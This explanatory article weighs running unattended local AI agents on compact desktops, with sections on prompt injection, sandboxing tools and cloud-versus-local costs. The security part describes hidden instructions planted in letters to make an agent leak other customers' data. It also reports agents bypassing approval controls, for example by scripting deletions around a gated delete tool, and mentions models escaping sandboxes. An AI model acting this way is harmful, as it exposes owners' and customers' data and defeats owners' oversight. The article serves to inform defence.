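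Windows may also send files out without the agent. During setup it often offers to back up the Documents folder to OneDrive, Microsoft's cloud storage. If the owner accepts, a letter saved there is in the cloud before the agent opens it. Microsoft is also planning Copilot features that combine local data, local models and cloud services, according to *Microsoft Touts 'Hybrid Intelligence,' Agent Security Push And New AI PCs* (Millward, 2026). An owner who wants a fully local setup has to check the settings of Windows and each connected service, as well as the choice of model.

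### What changes when nobody is watching

Someone using a chatbot reads each answer before acting on it, but an unattended agent acts without that check, so its mistakes continue until somebody looks. The letter agent runs about 62 times between six on Friday evening and eight on Monday morning, when the office opens. If it starts quoting an outdated refund policy that Friday evening and one new letter arrives each hour, the owner will find about sixty bad drafts on Monday. If she had let the agent send its replies, about sixty customers would have a written promise based on the old policy.

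Hermes alerts the owner when a job fails, but this job hasn't failed, because the model responded, the tools worked and the program delivered the result.

Requiring the owner's approval is the obvious safeguard, but it conflicts with the reason for buying an always-on machine. An agent that needs permission overnight must either wait until the owner wakes up or rely on permission she gave in advance. Broad advance permission lets the agent finish more work overnight, but it also lets the agent do more damage. The practical compromise is to let the agent do reversible things alone, such as writing drafts, and to hold payments, deletions and messages to other people until the owner approves them.

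The possible damage depends on what the agent can access. Windows normally gives a program the same access to files as the person who starts it, so an agent started from the owner's account can open her tax returns as easily as the letters. It may also have a browser signed in to her bank or shop, a stored key for her Gmail account and passwords in its settings files. The agent can misuse any of these by mistake or because an outsider has managed to direct it.

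### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a letter, a web page or a calendar invitation. The attack works because a language model receives the owner's request and that material as one continuous text. Developers train models to treat only the owner's part as instructions, but nothing in the model enforces the distinction. For example, a letter might include a paragraph, perhaps in white type on a white page, with instructions to add another customer's details to the agent's reply.

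The attacker only has to get the agent to read their text, which doesn't require access to the computer. The harm is greatest when the agent also has private information and a way to send it out. The letter job meets all three conditions, because strangers write the letters, the folder holds other customers' data, and the agent can send messages.

Running the model locally doesn't prevent an attacker from stealing information through prompt injection. The injected text reaches a local model the same way it reaches a cloud model, and the stolen information leaves through the agent's own tools. An agent with lasting memory might also save the attacker's instruction as a note or a skill and follow it again weeks later.

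A low failure rate offers little comfort because an attacker can keep trying. If a model resists 99 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Nvidia's *Build Personal AI Agents on Windows PCs with New Tools* (2026) cites "real prompt injection risks" as a reason to keep agents away from the full system.

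Łysoń set a trap for the model in his invoice experiment, and the scripts he wrote could refuse any request he had not allowed. This design is sound because the data stays safe even if the trap works.

### Agents that went around their limits

Agents can also exceed their authority without an attacker. When Nvidia released a set of safety tools in September 2026, it cited recent security incidents in which agents had bypassed controls in the application layer, the ordinary software around the model, to finish their tasks (*NVIDIA Launches Open Agent Safety Platform to Secure Agents*).

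Such a control could fail in an ordinary office. Suppose the agent program asks the owner for approval before its delete tool removes a file. If she tells the agent to free up space on the drive, it might write a short script that removes files directly. She would never see an approval request, because only the delete tool triggers one.

Nvidia was promoting its own tools, and the pattern it described doesn't show how often an agent that sorts invoices will do something harmful. A wrong setting can also cause harm. An owner testing a new agent might connect her real mailbox by mistake instead of a practice one, and the agent's trial replies would go to customers. A household that sets up its own agent usually has nobody to check the settings.

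### How a sandbox limits the agent

A sandbox limits a program to the files and network addresses that a policy allows. For the letter job, the policy might let the agent read the letters folder, write to the drafts folder, and connect to the local model and Telegram. Even if the agent follows an injected instruction to open the tax returns, the operating system denies it access.

The policy has to be kept where the agent can't change it. In its October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, Microsoft wrote that "an agent cannot be its own security authority" and gave the example of a coding agent that updates a website. The agent may need to read the live server's configuration, and it might decide that changing the configuration is the quickest way to finish. A policy can let the agent read the configuration but not change it.

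Nvidia and Microsoft offer several layers of protection, which differ in what the owner has to do to get them.

| Protection | What it isolates or limits | On by default? | Available by November 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) | Files, network, processes and screen access of a program or of code the agent writes | No, each agent program has to adopt it | Yes, from 7 October |
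| OpenShell | The whole agent, with rules for files, network and choice of model | Not established for the desktops | Yes, but some Windows programs were still adding it in December |
| NemoClaw | Installs an agent together with OpenShell and local models | Yes, once the owner installs NemoClaw | Yes, on Linux and through WSL |
| Microsoft Defender | Looks for prompt injection and other attacks on agents | Microsoft offers it to all Defender users | Yes, according to Microsoft in June |
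| Agent identities and central controls | Separate the agent's activity from a person's and let companies set policies | No | No, still promised "soon" in October |

### Microsoft's protections

MXC is a library that developers build into their programs, so an owner can't switch it on for an agent that wasn't built with it. It offers more than one level of isolation. According to Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), process isolation restricts a single program within the owner's environment, while session isolation runs the agent under a different Windows account, away from the owner's desktop and clipboard. Session isolation suits a long-running agent better, and it lets Windows record which actions were the agent's.

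The Executive Brief's *Microsoft's MXC sandbox tackles AI's biggest risk* describes a Microsoft demonstration of MXC. A developer told OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to delete every file on the desktop, and MXC stopped it. This shows that MXC can contain a plain destructive command, but a skilled attacker looking for a gap in the sandbox would be harder to stop.

During the preview, Microsoft warned in MXC's documentation that users shouldn't treat any of its profiles as security boundaries. According to a developer's public notes, *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, Microsoft removed the warning on 6 October, the day before the stable release, without changing the underlying isolation. Some earlier gaps had closed by then, and Windows now enforces lists of forbidden folders. The notes still recommend treating MXC as a guardrail against accidents, not a barrier to a determined attacker.

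That level of trust seems right for now. In its June post, Microsoft mentioned research showing that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes, and proposed small virtual machines for riskier work. Each virtual machine has its own operating system, which isolates the agent more strongly, but they were still experimental in October.

### OpenShell and NemoClaw

OpenShell puts the whole agent in a sandbox. Nvidia says OpenShell's controls act in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and still apply when the agent runs code it has written or starts other programs. OpenShell forbids whatever its policy doesn't allow, according to Blockchain News. The agent can propose a change to the policy, but a person must approve it.

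Those strict defaults help only if the agent runs inside OpenShell. Microsoft said in June that Hermes's new Windows program would integrate both OpenShell and MXC. Nvidia, Microsoft and Nous Research don't seem to have said that the desktops come with either protection already active for Hermes. Other developers were slow to add OpenShell. In the first week of December, Perplexity, an AI search company, was only about to offer it in its Windows program, as a beta (Delgado, 2026, *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access to Open Source*).

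NemoClaw is a surer option because its installer sets up the sandbox automatically. Nvidia added support for Hermes in June, and Walker recommended NemoClaw's blueprints (ready-made setups) for the new desktops. On Windows, NemoClaw needs WSL, the Linux environment. WSL alone gives little protection because Linux programs in it can normally open the Windows drives, so keeping the agent out of them depends on the sandbox.

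Nvidia recommended the Windows version of Hermes because it gives the agent easier access to Windows programs and files, but a sandbox is meant to restrict that access. NemoClaw is safer by default but less convenient for someone who works entirely in Windows.

### What no sandbox can decide

Suppose the office gives its agent access to Gmail. The policy must allow connections to Google, and Google accepts the agent's requests because they carry the owner's credentials. If the agent follows a hidden instruction to forward an old message, the sandbox won't block it, because an approved program is contacting an approved address.

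CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026) describes the basic limit of local containment: a sandbox can keep a program away from files and network addresses, but it can't determine whether a signed-in account should change something on a remote service. Blockchain News reports that OpenShell's rules can distinguish between types of request to the same address, which narrows the gap somewhat. A policy could then permit reading mail and block sending it. The owner still has to know what each type of request does, and the distinction doesn't help when a job requires sending mail.

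The dependable remedy is to limit the accounts the agent uses. It can't leak the owner's medical correspondence from a mailbox that holds only customer letters, or spend £5,000 on a payment card with a £50 limit.

### Whether a separate machine helps

Microsoft's clearest case for separation concerns Windows 365 for Agents, which runs an agent on a rented PC in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft argues that an attack would affect only that disposable machine. A compact desktop offers a similar benefit at home. The agent can't delete files or use browser sessions that exist only on the owner's laptop. If something goes wrong, the owner can unplug the box and reinstall Windows without losing her own work.

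In its early publicity in June, by contrast, Nvidia said agents had spread slowly because they were difficult to run safely on people's *primary* PCs, and it presented OpenShell as the solution.

The owner can easily lose this separation during setup. If she signs in with her usual Microsoft account and turns on OneDrive, her documents appear on the new machine. When the agent deletes a synced file, OneDrive deletes it from her laptop too, although she can recover it from the online recycle bin for a limited time. Browser sync can also copy her saved passwords. Once the agent has access to her email, calendar and cloud storage, running it on a separate computer protects little except files stored only on her laptop.

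The desktop may also be able to reach shared folders, a backup drive or the router's settings page over the home network. Putting it on a guest network would block most of this access, but would usually also block the office's shared folder and PAIR's connection to the laptop. Using a separate machine doesn't isolate the agent if the owner uses PAIR, because the agent stays on the laptop alongside the laptop's files and accounts.

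Separation works best for jobs that need little access. An agent that renders animations overnight needs one project folder. The letter agent needs its own mailbox, one shared folder and permission to write drafts, so a successful attack would expose only customer correspondence. That would still be serious for the customers, but the attacker couldn't reach the owner's bank account or family photographs. Nvidia's "Sunday Reset", in which Hermes sorts a personal inbox, needs the account the owner most wants to protect, so it is about as risky on a new desktop as on an old laptop.

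## How do they compare with cloud agents and with other computers?

Walker argued for local models partly because they have no per-token charges. The savings depend on what the same tokens would cost in the cloud, and in late 2026 they cost very little for the open-weight models that fit on these desktops.

The fairest comparison uses gpt-oss-120b, because anyone can run it at home or rent the same model. OpenRouter, which passes requests to hosting companies, lists their prices in *OpenAI: gpt-oss-120b*. In late November, the cheapest of about 20 hosts charged $0.03 per million input tokens (the text the model reads) and $0.15 per million output tokens (the text it writes). The most common price was $0.15 for input and $0.60 for output. Nemotron 3 Super, a model of similar size, cost $0.10 and $0.50 in mid-2026, according to DeepInfra's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Super 120B A12B*.

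### What a desktop's daily output is worth

A desktop running nonstop at 40 tokens a second writes about 3.5 million tokens a day. That speed is realistic, since *Does the code compile?* (Ivanov, 2026) reports 39 tokens a second for the same model on an ASUS mini PC with the related GB10 chip. The cheapest host would charge 52 cents for that many tokens, and a host with the most common price would charge $2.07.

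An agent also reads, usually more than it writes. If it reads ten tokens of new text for each token it writes, and the machine reads 1,700 tokens a second, reading takes about a fifth of the machine's time. In a day, the agent would read 28 million tokens and write 2.8 million. The same work would cost $1.26 at the cheapest host and $5.88 at the most common price.

The cheapest hosts are slower than the desktop. The two that charged $0.03 and $0.15 generated 11 and 22 tokens a second. But a host that charged $0.05 and $0.25 generated 203, so fast hosting is also inexpensive.

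### Electricity and the time to recover the price

Running around the clock at its 140 W limit, the chip uses about 100 kWh a month, which costs about $20 at an assumed rate of 20 cents per kWh. The drive, the fans and power supply losses add to that cost, though the chip usually draws less than 140 W while a model is generating text.

An always-on machine also uses power while idle. Tom's Hardware measured about 35 W for an idle DGX Spark without a monitor. If an RTX Spark desktop idles at the same level and works two hours a day, it uses about 32 kWh a month, or $6 of electricity, nearly three-quarters of it while idle.

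By 28 November, Microsoft's Surface RTX Spark Dev Box was in stock at $5,999.99. It was the cheapest RTX Spark desktop with 128 GB that Voltgrid News' *A 128 GB AI Box Costs $3,499.99 on Strix Halo* (2026) found in makers' US shops that day. The table shows how long the Dev Box's owner would take to recover that price. "Mixed work" means ten tokens read for each one written.

| Use | Cloud price | Cloud bill avoided per month | Electricity per month | Time to recover $6,000 |
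|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing all day | Cheapest | $16 | $20 | Never |
| Writing all day | Most common | $62 | $20 | 12 years |
| Mixed work all day | Cheapest | $38 | $20 | 28 years |
| Mixed work all day | Most common | $176 | $20 | 3 years |
| Mixed work, two hours a day | Cheapest | $3 | $6 | Never |
| Mixed work, two hours a day | Most common | $15 | $6 | 60 years |

In two of the six cases, the electricity alone costs more than renting the model. An owner would recover the desktop's price in three years only if the agent worked every minute of every day and the owner would otherwise have paid five times the cheapest price for input.

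Batching would shorten these times, though probably by less for a mixture-of-experts model such as gpt-oss-120b than for the dense model in StorageReview's test.

### When an agent rereads the same text

Agent sessions with many rounds favor the desktop much more, because the agent resends the whole session's text in every round and cloud hosts charge for it each time. Some hosts discount text still in their cache, while others charge full price.

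In the job with forty invoices, the agent sends about 2.6 million tokens of input over 120 rounds, of which only 44,000 are new. The cheapest host that discounts cached text would charge about 4 cents for the job. At the most common price, with no discount, it would cost 40 cents. The desktop keeps its cache in memory at no charge, finishes in five and a half minutes and uses a quarter of a cent's worth of electricity.

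If each job saves 40 cents, the owner recovers $6,000 after 15,000 jobs, which a desktop that did nothing else could finish in 57 days. If each job saves 4 cents, recovering the money would take about 19 months. These are the best cases for the desktop, and they assume more than 10,000 invoices a day. With one batch a night, 15,000 jobs would take 41 years.

A business with that many invoices could also reduce its cloud bill by starting a new session for each one to keep the text short. Forty invoices would then cost about 2 cents at the most common price, plus a charge for sending the agent's standing instructions each time.

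If the desktop replaces a cloud model that costs ten times the most common price, two hours of mixed work a day would cost $147 a month in the cloud, and the owner would recover the purchase price in about three and a half years. This comparison holds only if the local model can do the same work, and test results on OpenRouter's page suggest that gpt-oss-120b often can't. It scored 66 percent on a simulation of telephone-company customer support but only 3 percent on APEX-Agents-AA, a test of longer professional tasks.

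### Agents by subscription

Most people who want a personal agent don't need to buy tokens. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened its cloud agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. They run in OpenAI's data centers, so they keep working when the user's computer is off or the power is out at home.

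The Surface desktop costs as much as 25 years of that subscription. A desktop working around the clock would use about $20 of electricity a month, as much as the subscription costs.

The next table compares three arrangements for an agent that works two hours a day over three years. The cheap PC, assumed to cost $200 second-hand and draw 10 W, runs only the agent program, while the model runs in the cloud.

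| Arrangement | Purchase | Monthly cost | Three-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface RTX Spark Dev Box with a local model | $6,000 | $6 | $6,230 |
| Cheap PC with gpt-oss-120b in the cloud, at the most common price | $200 | $16 | $780 |
| Dots | None | $20 | $720 |

The three don't provide the same service. A subscriber gets OpenAI's agent and can't replace its model. Services with a flat monthly price normally limit usage, so $20 is unlikely to buy an agent that processes documents all day. A cloud agent also can't open a folder on an office computer unless the owner uploads the files or connects the computer to the service.

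Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has called the local alternative "unmetered intelligence", which Ackerman (2026), in *The Era of the AI Super-Desktop Has Arrived*, explained as "no subscription, no per-token fee". That is accurate for someone who has already bought the machine, but $6,000 spread over three years is $167 a month, whether or not the agent does any work.

### What the calculation leaves out

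Some buyers have reasons other than token prices to own the hardware. Alex Ellis, who runs the software company OpenFaaS, gave privacy as his first reason for buying four DGX Sparks. In *How and Why We Bought 4x DGX Sparks* (Ellis, 2026), he objected that cloud providers receive every token and that many keep conversations to improve their models. Even customers who opt out may have their text kept for up to 30 days. Ellis also wanted to run models too large for any single consumer graphics card. He called the purchase of the last two machines "painful and hard to justify", which suggests he didn't expect them to save money.

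Owners also control how long a model stays available to them. Doubleword's *Nemotron-3-Super-120B* shows that the cloud host withdrew this model on 30 October 2026 and told customers to use a smaller one from another developer. Someone who has spent months adjusting an agent's instructions to one model may then have to redo much of that work. Other hosts may still offer the old model, but a copy on the owner's drive will run for as long as the computer does.

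If the buyer needs a PC anyway, only the extra cost belongs in the comparison. For someone who would otherwise have spent $2,000 on a computer for video editing, that is $4,000. At the most common cloud price, the savings would cover the extra cost in about two years if the computer did mixed work all day, but would still take 40 years at two hours a day.

Resale value is harder to predict. In December 2025, AMD recorded a market price of $4,000 for a DGX Spark with 128 GB. By October 2026, Nvidia was asking $4,999 for a version with half the memory (Kampman, 2026, *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline*). Early buyers could probably have sold without a loss, which is unusual for a computer. Buyers at the end of 2026 paid more, so they could lose more if memory becomes cheap again. If the Surface sells for half its price after three years, its net cost will be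 about $3,200, still four times that of the cheap PC with a cloud model.

### Other computers that run the same models

Buyers who want to run a model locally can choose among several kinds of machine. Prices for the 128 GB compact machines, except Apple's, come from Voltgrid News. The starting price for laptops comes from *Pre-orders are live on Nvidia RTX Spark devices* (Roach, 2026). CUDA is Nvidia's software platform for programming its graphics processors, and much AI software supports it first.

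| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth | Operating system | AI software | US price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Surface RTX Spark Dev Box | 128 GB | About 300 GB/s | Windows on Arm | CUDA | $5,999.99 with 2 TB |
| Dell Creator Edition Desktop (RTX Spark) | 128 GB | About 300 GB/s | Windows on Arm | CUDA | $7,590 with 2 TB |
| RTX Spark laptops | Up to 128 GB | About 300 GB/s | Windows on Arm, experimental Linux | CUDA | From $2,599; 128 GB costs more |
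| Nvidia DGX Spark (GB10) | 64 or 128 GB | 273 GB/s | Linux | CUDA | $4,999 with 64 GB |
| Dell Pro Precision (GB10) | 64 or 128 GB | 273 GB/s | Linux | CUDA | $7,901 with 128 GB and 2 TB |
| GMKtec EVO-X2 (AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395) | 128 GB | 256 GB/s | Windows or Linux | ROCm, Vulkan | $3,499.99 with 1 TB |
| Beelink GTR9 Pro 495 (newer AMD chip) | 128 GB | Not established | Windows or Linux | ROCm, Vulkan | $4,799 with 2 TB |
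| Apple Mac Studio (M4 Max) | Up to 128 GB | 546 GB/s | macOS | Metal, MLX | About $4,700 at an earlier comparison |
| Apple Mac mini (M4 Pro) | Up to 64 GB | 273 GB/s | macOS | Metal, MLX | Not established |

### What a buyer gives up for Windows

The easiest way to answer Kampman's question about what buyers would give up for Windows is to compare RTX Spark desktops with the DGX Spark, which runs Linux on nearly the same chip.

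Dell sells both RTX Spark and GB10 machines with 128 GB of memory and a 2 TB drive. The GB10 version costs $311 more, or about 4 percent. It comes with Nvidia's version of Linux and a ConnectX-7 network adapter, which is far faster than the 10-gigabit Ethernet on RTX Spark desktops.

The adapter lets several machines pool their memory to run one model. Nvidia raised the limit to eight machines on 1 December (Delgado, 2026, *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access*). Owners can connect up to four directly with cables, but eight need a network switch. Eight machines have about 1 TB of memory in total, enough for the very large open-weight models that no single desktop can load, and would cost about $63,000 at Dell's price. PAIR, the routing software for RTX Spark, can't combine memory, so someone who may later need a larger model has a good reason to choose GB10.

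Linux also suits an unattended agent better, because Hermes and NemoClaw need less setup there. The owner avoids Windows' automatic restarts but has to schedule Linux updates.

The main drawback of choosing Linux is losing Windows programs. An office that depends on Adobe's software, or on a bookkeeping program without a Linux version, can't easily use a DGX Spark as its everyday PC. Games are less of an obstacle than they used to be. In *Dell's version of the DGX Spark fixes pain points*, Geerling describes installing Steam on Dell's GB10 machine and running Windows games, including *Cyberpunk 2077*, through translation software. Ackerman ran the same game on the EdgeMesa at about 66 frames a second with medium ray tracing. He acknowledged that many AI developers prefer Linux, but he felt more comfortable in Windows.

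The 64 GB models cost almost the same. Nvidia's smaller DGX Spark started at $4,999 in October, and Amazon listed the 64 GB GR1X at $4,999.99 in November. The DGX Spark is better for a buyer who wants a machine only for agents, and the GR1X is better for one who also wants a Windows PC.

Buyers' choice may depend on what is in stock. In October, *Nvidia's DGX Spark has a match from Dell, minus the markup* (Clark, 2026) compared Nvidia's own DGX Spark to "gold-dust" and reported that Dell's version cost $1,000 less. On 28 November, Dell's was the only GB10 machine with 128 GB that Voltgrid News found in stock. ASUS's cheaper version, priced at $5,999 with a 1 TB drive, had sold out.

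RTX Spark owners may eventually have both Windows and Linux on one machine. Delgado announced experimental versions of two Linux systems, Ubuntu and Omarchy, for RTX Spark laptops, and owners can install them alongside Windows. Nvidia warned that compatibility varies by device. The announcement was about laptops, so buying a desktop now to run Linux would be a risk.

### AMD's cheaper machines

Computers with AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 (Strix Halo) chip offer the same 128 GB of unified memory for much less money. One of them, the GMKtec EVO-X2, costs $3,649.99 with a 2 TB drive, $2,350 less than the Surface.

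Its memory is slightly slower, at 256 GB/s according to StorageReview's *AMD Ryzen AI Halo review*. That review covers the Ryzen AI Halo, AMD's own mini PC with the same chip. Signal65's *AMD Ryzen AI Halo First Look* compared the Halo with the DGX Spark on a single round of an agent's work. Each machine started with 32,000 tokens in its cache, read a new tool result of 512 tokens and wrote 128 tokens.

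| | AMD Ryzen AI Halo | DGX Spark |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b: wait before the first token | 1.3 s | 0.41 s |
| gpt-oss-120b: writing speed, tokens a second | 43.3 | 38.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b: whole round | 4.3 s | 3.7 s |
| Qwen3.6 27B: wait before the first token | 2.9 s | 0.77 s |
| Qwen3.6 27B: writing speed, tokens a second | 11.6 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3.6 27B: whole round | 14 s | 12.7 s |

Nvidia's chip processes input about three times as fast as AMD's, but AMD's generates output slightly faster, so the better machine depends on the job. At these speeds, gpt-oss-120b would take about 7 minutes to run the 120 rounds of the invoice job on the AMD machine and 6 on the DGX Spark. If it generated 1,000 tokens of reasoning in each round, the AMD machine would finish first, in 49 minutes compared with 53 for the DGX Spark. An RTX Spark desktop should perform much like the DGX Spark. For someone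 whose agent works overnight, neither difference is worth $2,350.

AMD's hardware is slow when a model has to read a very long text from the beginning. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Ryzen AI Halo review* reported waits of two to four minutes before the first word in its most extreme tests. That would annoy a programmer waiting for a coding assistant. The wait is acceptable for an unattended agent, although it returns whenever the agent's program loses its cache of the text already read.

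AMD's *Designed for the Agentic Era* advertises agent work up to 34 percent faster on AMD's hardware than on the DGX Spark, based on the company's own tests in July 2026. AMD argues that agents also depend on the ordinary processor, which runs tools and smaller helper programs while the graphics processor runs the main model. That argument is reasonable for jobs with heavy tool use, but the 34 percent figure is the most favorable result, and AMD chose the tasks.

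These machines are ordinary PCs, so they also avoid the driver and translation problems of Windows on Arm. The blog post *NVIDIA Spark vs AMD Ryzen AI Max* described this normality as the main attraction. The buyer gives up CUDA, however. That matters to developers who train models or use new research code, but less to someone who only runs finished models in llama.cpp, which also supports AMD's chips.

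Tom's Hardware was lukewarm about AMD's own machine because, at $3,999, it cost nearly as much as a faster and more refined GB10 computer. That objection was much weaker by late November, when the cheapest GB10 machine with 128 GB cost $5,999 and was out of stock.

AMD's newer generation, Gorgon Halo, was ahead for models that need more than 128 GB. Amir pointed out in October that those machines already offered 192 GB. That is enough for a model with about 300 billion parameters at 4 bits each, which takes up 150 GB. A model of that size would generate text at a useful speed only if it used a mixture-of-experts design.

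In Tom's Guide's *Nvidia RTX Spark mini PC benchmarks*, England called an RTX Spark desktop "power user heaven, wallet hell". The $2,350 difference is roughly what a buyer pays for Nvidia's chip rather than for the ability to load large models. The chip provides CUDA, faster reading and better graphics, which may well justify the price for people who make images and 3D scenes or develop with Nvidia's tools. AMD is the better choice for a household or small office that wants a local agent at the lowest price.

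### A graphics card for smaller models

Buyers who are content with a model of about 27 billion parameters don't need 128 GB of memory, and a conventional desktop may serve them better. Voltgrid News compared StorageReview's test results for Qwen3.8 27B. On a single request, Corsair's FlexPrime V20C generated 19.8 tokens a second, the GR1X 13.1, and Dell's 64 GB GB10 machine 11.0. The Corsair costs $3,999.99, and its Intel graphics card has 608 GB/s of memory bandwidth, about twice that of RTX Spark.

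The Corsair was faster with a single request, but with eight simultaneous requests the GR1X produced 40.0 tokens a second in total and the Corsair 35.4. Voltgrid News cautioned that the machines ran different operating systems and that the reviews of the RTX Spark desktops didn't state how long the texts were, so small differences mean little. The single-request gap is large enough to take seriously. One person's agent would take about two-thirds as long to write its output on the Corsair as on the GR1X. An office that sends several requests at once would gain slightly from RTX Spark.

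### Apple's Macs

Apple's Mac Studio also has unified memory, but with much higher bandwidth. Tom's Hardware compared the M4 Max version, which has 546 GB/s of bandwidth, with the DGX Spark and expected the Mac to generate text faster. As a rule of thumb, a machine reaches about half its theoretical maximum speed, so the M4 Max should generate about 20 tokens a second with Qwen3.8 27B, about 50% faster than the GR1X. At the time of the comparison, the DGX Spark cost $4,000, and a Mac Studio with similar memory and storage cost about $700 more.

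Macs don't support CUDA, and the M4 generation is slower than Nvidia's chip at reading long documents because it does less arithmetic per second. The Mac Studio would suit someone who already uses a Mac and whose agent writes long outputs, such as reports or program code, from short inputs.

The M4 Pro Mac mini has half the bandwidth and at most 64 GB of memory, so it can't load gpt-oss-120b and leave enough memory to use it. It can run Qwen3.8 27B, probably at about the same speed as the DGX Spark. A basic Mac mini can also serve as a small, quiet computer for running an agent program whose model is in the cloud. All these figures are for the M4 generation, and Apple's prices and memory options may have changed since, so buyers should check both the exact chip's bandwidth and the amount of memory.

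### A laptop left plugged in

For an agent that mostly writes text, an RTX Spark laptop with enough memory is nearly as good as the desktop. Someone who needs a new laptop anyway, and whose agent mostly works at night, can leave the laptop on a desk with automatic sleep turned off and avoid buying a second machine.

The cheaper configurations are useful for smaller models. Ackerman tested a Lenovo laptop with 32 GB of memory and the 18-core version of the chip. Qwen3.8 27B uses about 16 GB, leaving the other half for Windows, the agent program and a moderately long text. During the day, though, Qwen would compete for memory with whatever the laptop's owner was doing. The laptop also couldn't load gpt-oss-120b.

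A small office that needs answers all day, or an owner who travels often, is still better off running a local model on a separate desktop, but that desktop doesn't need an Nvidia chip.
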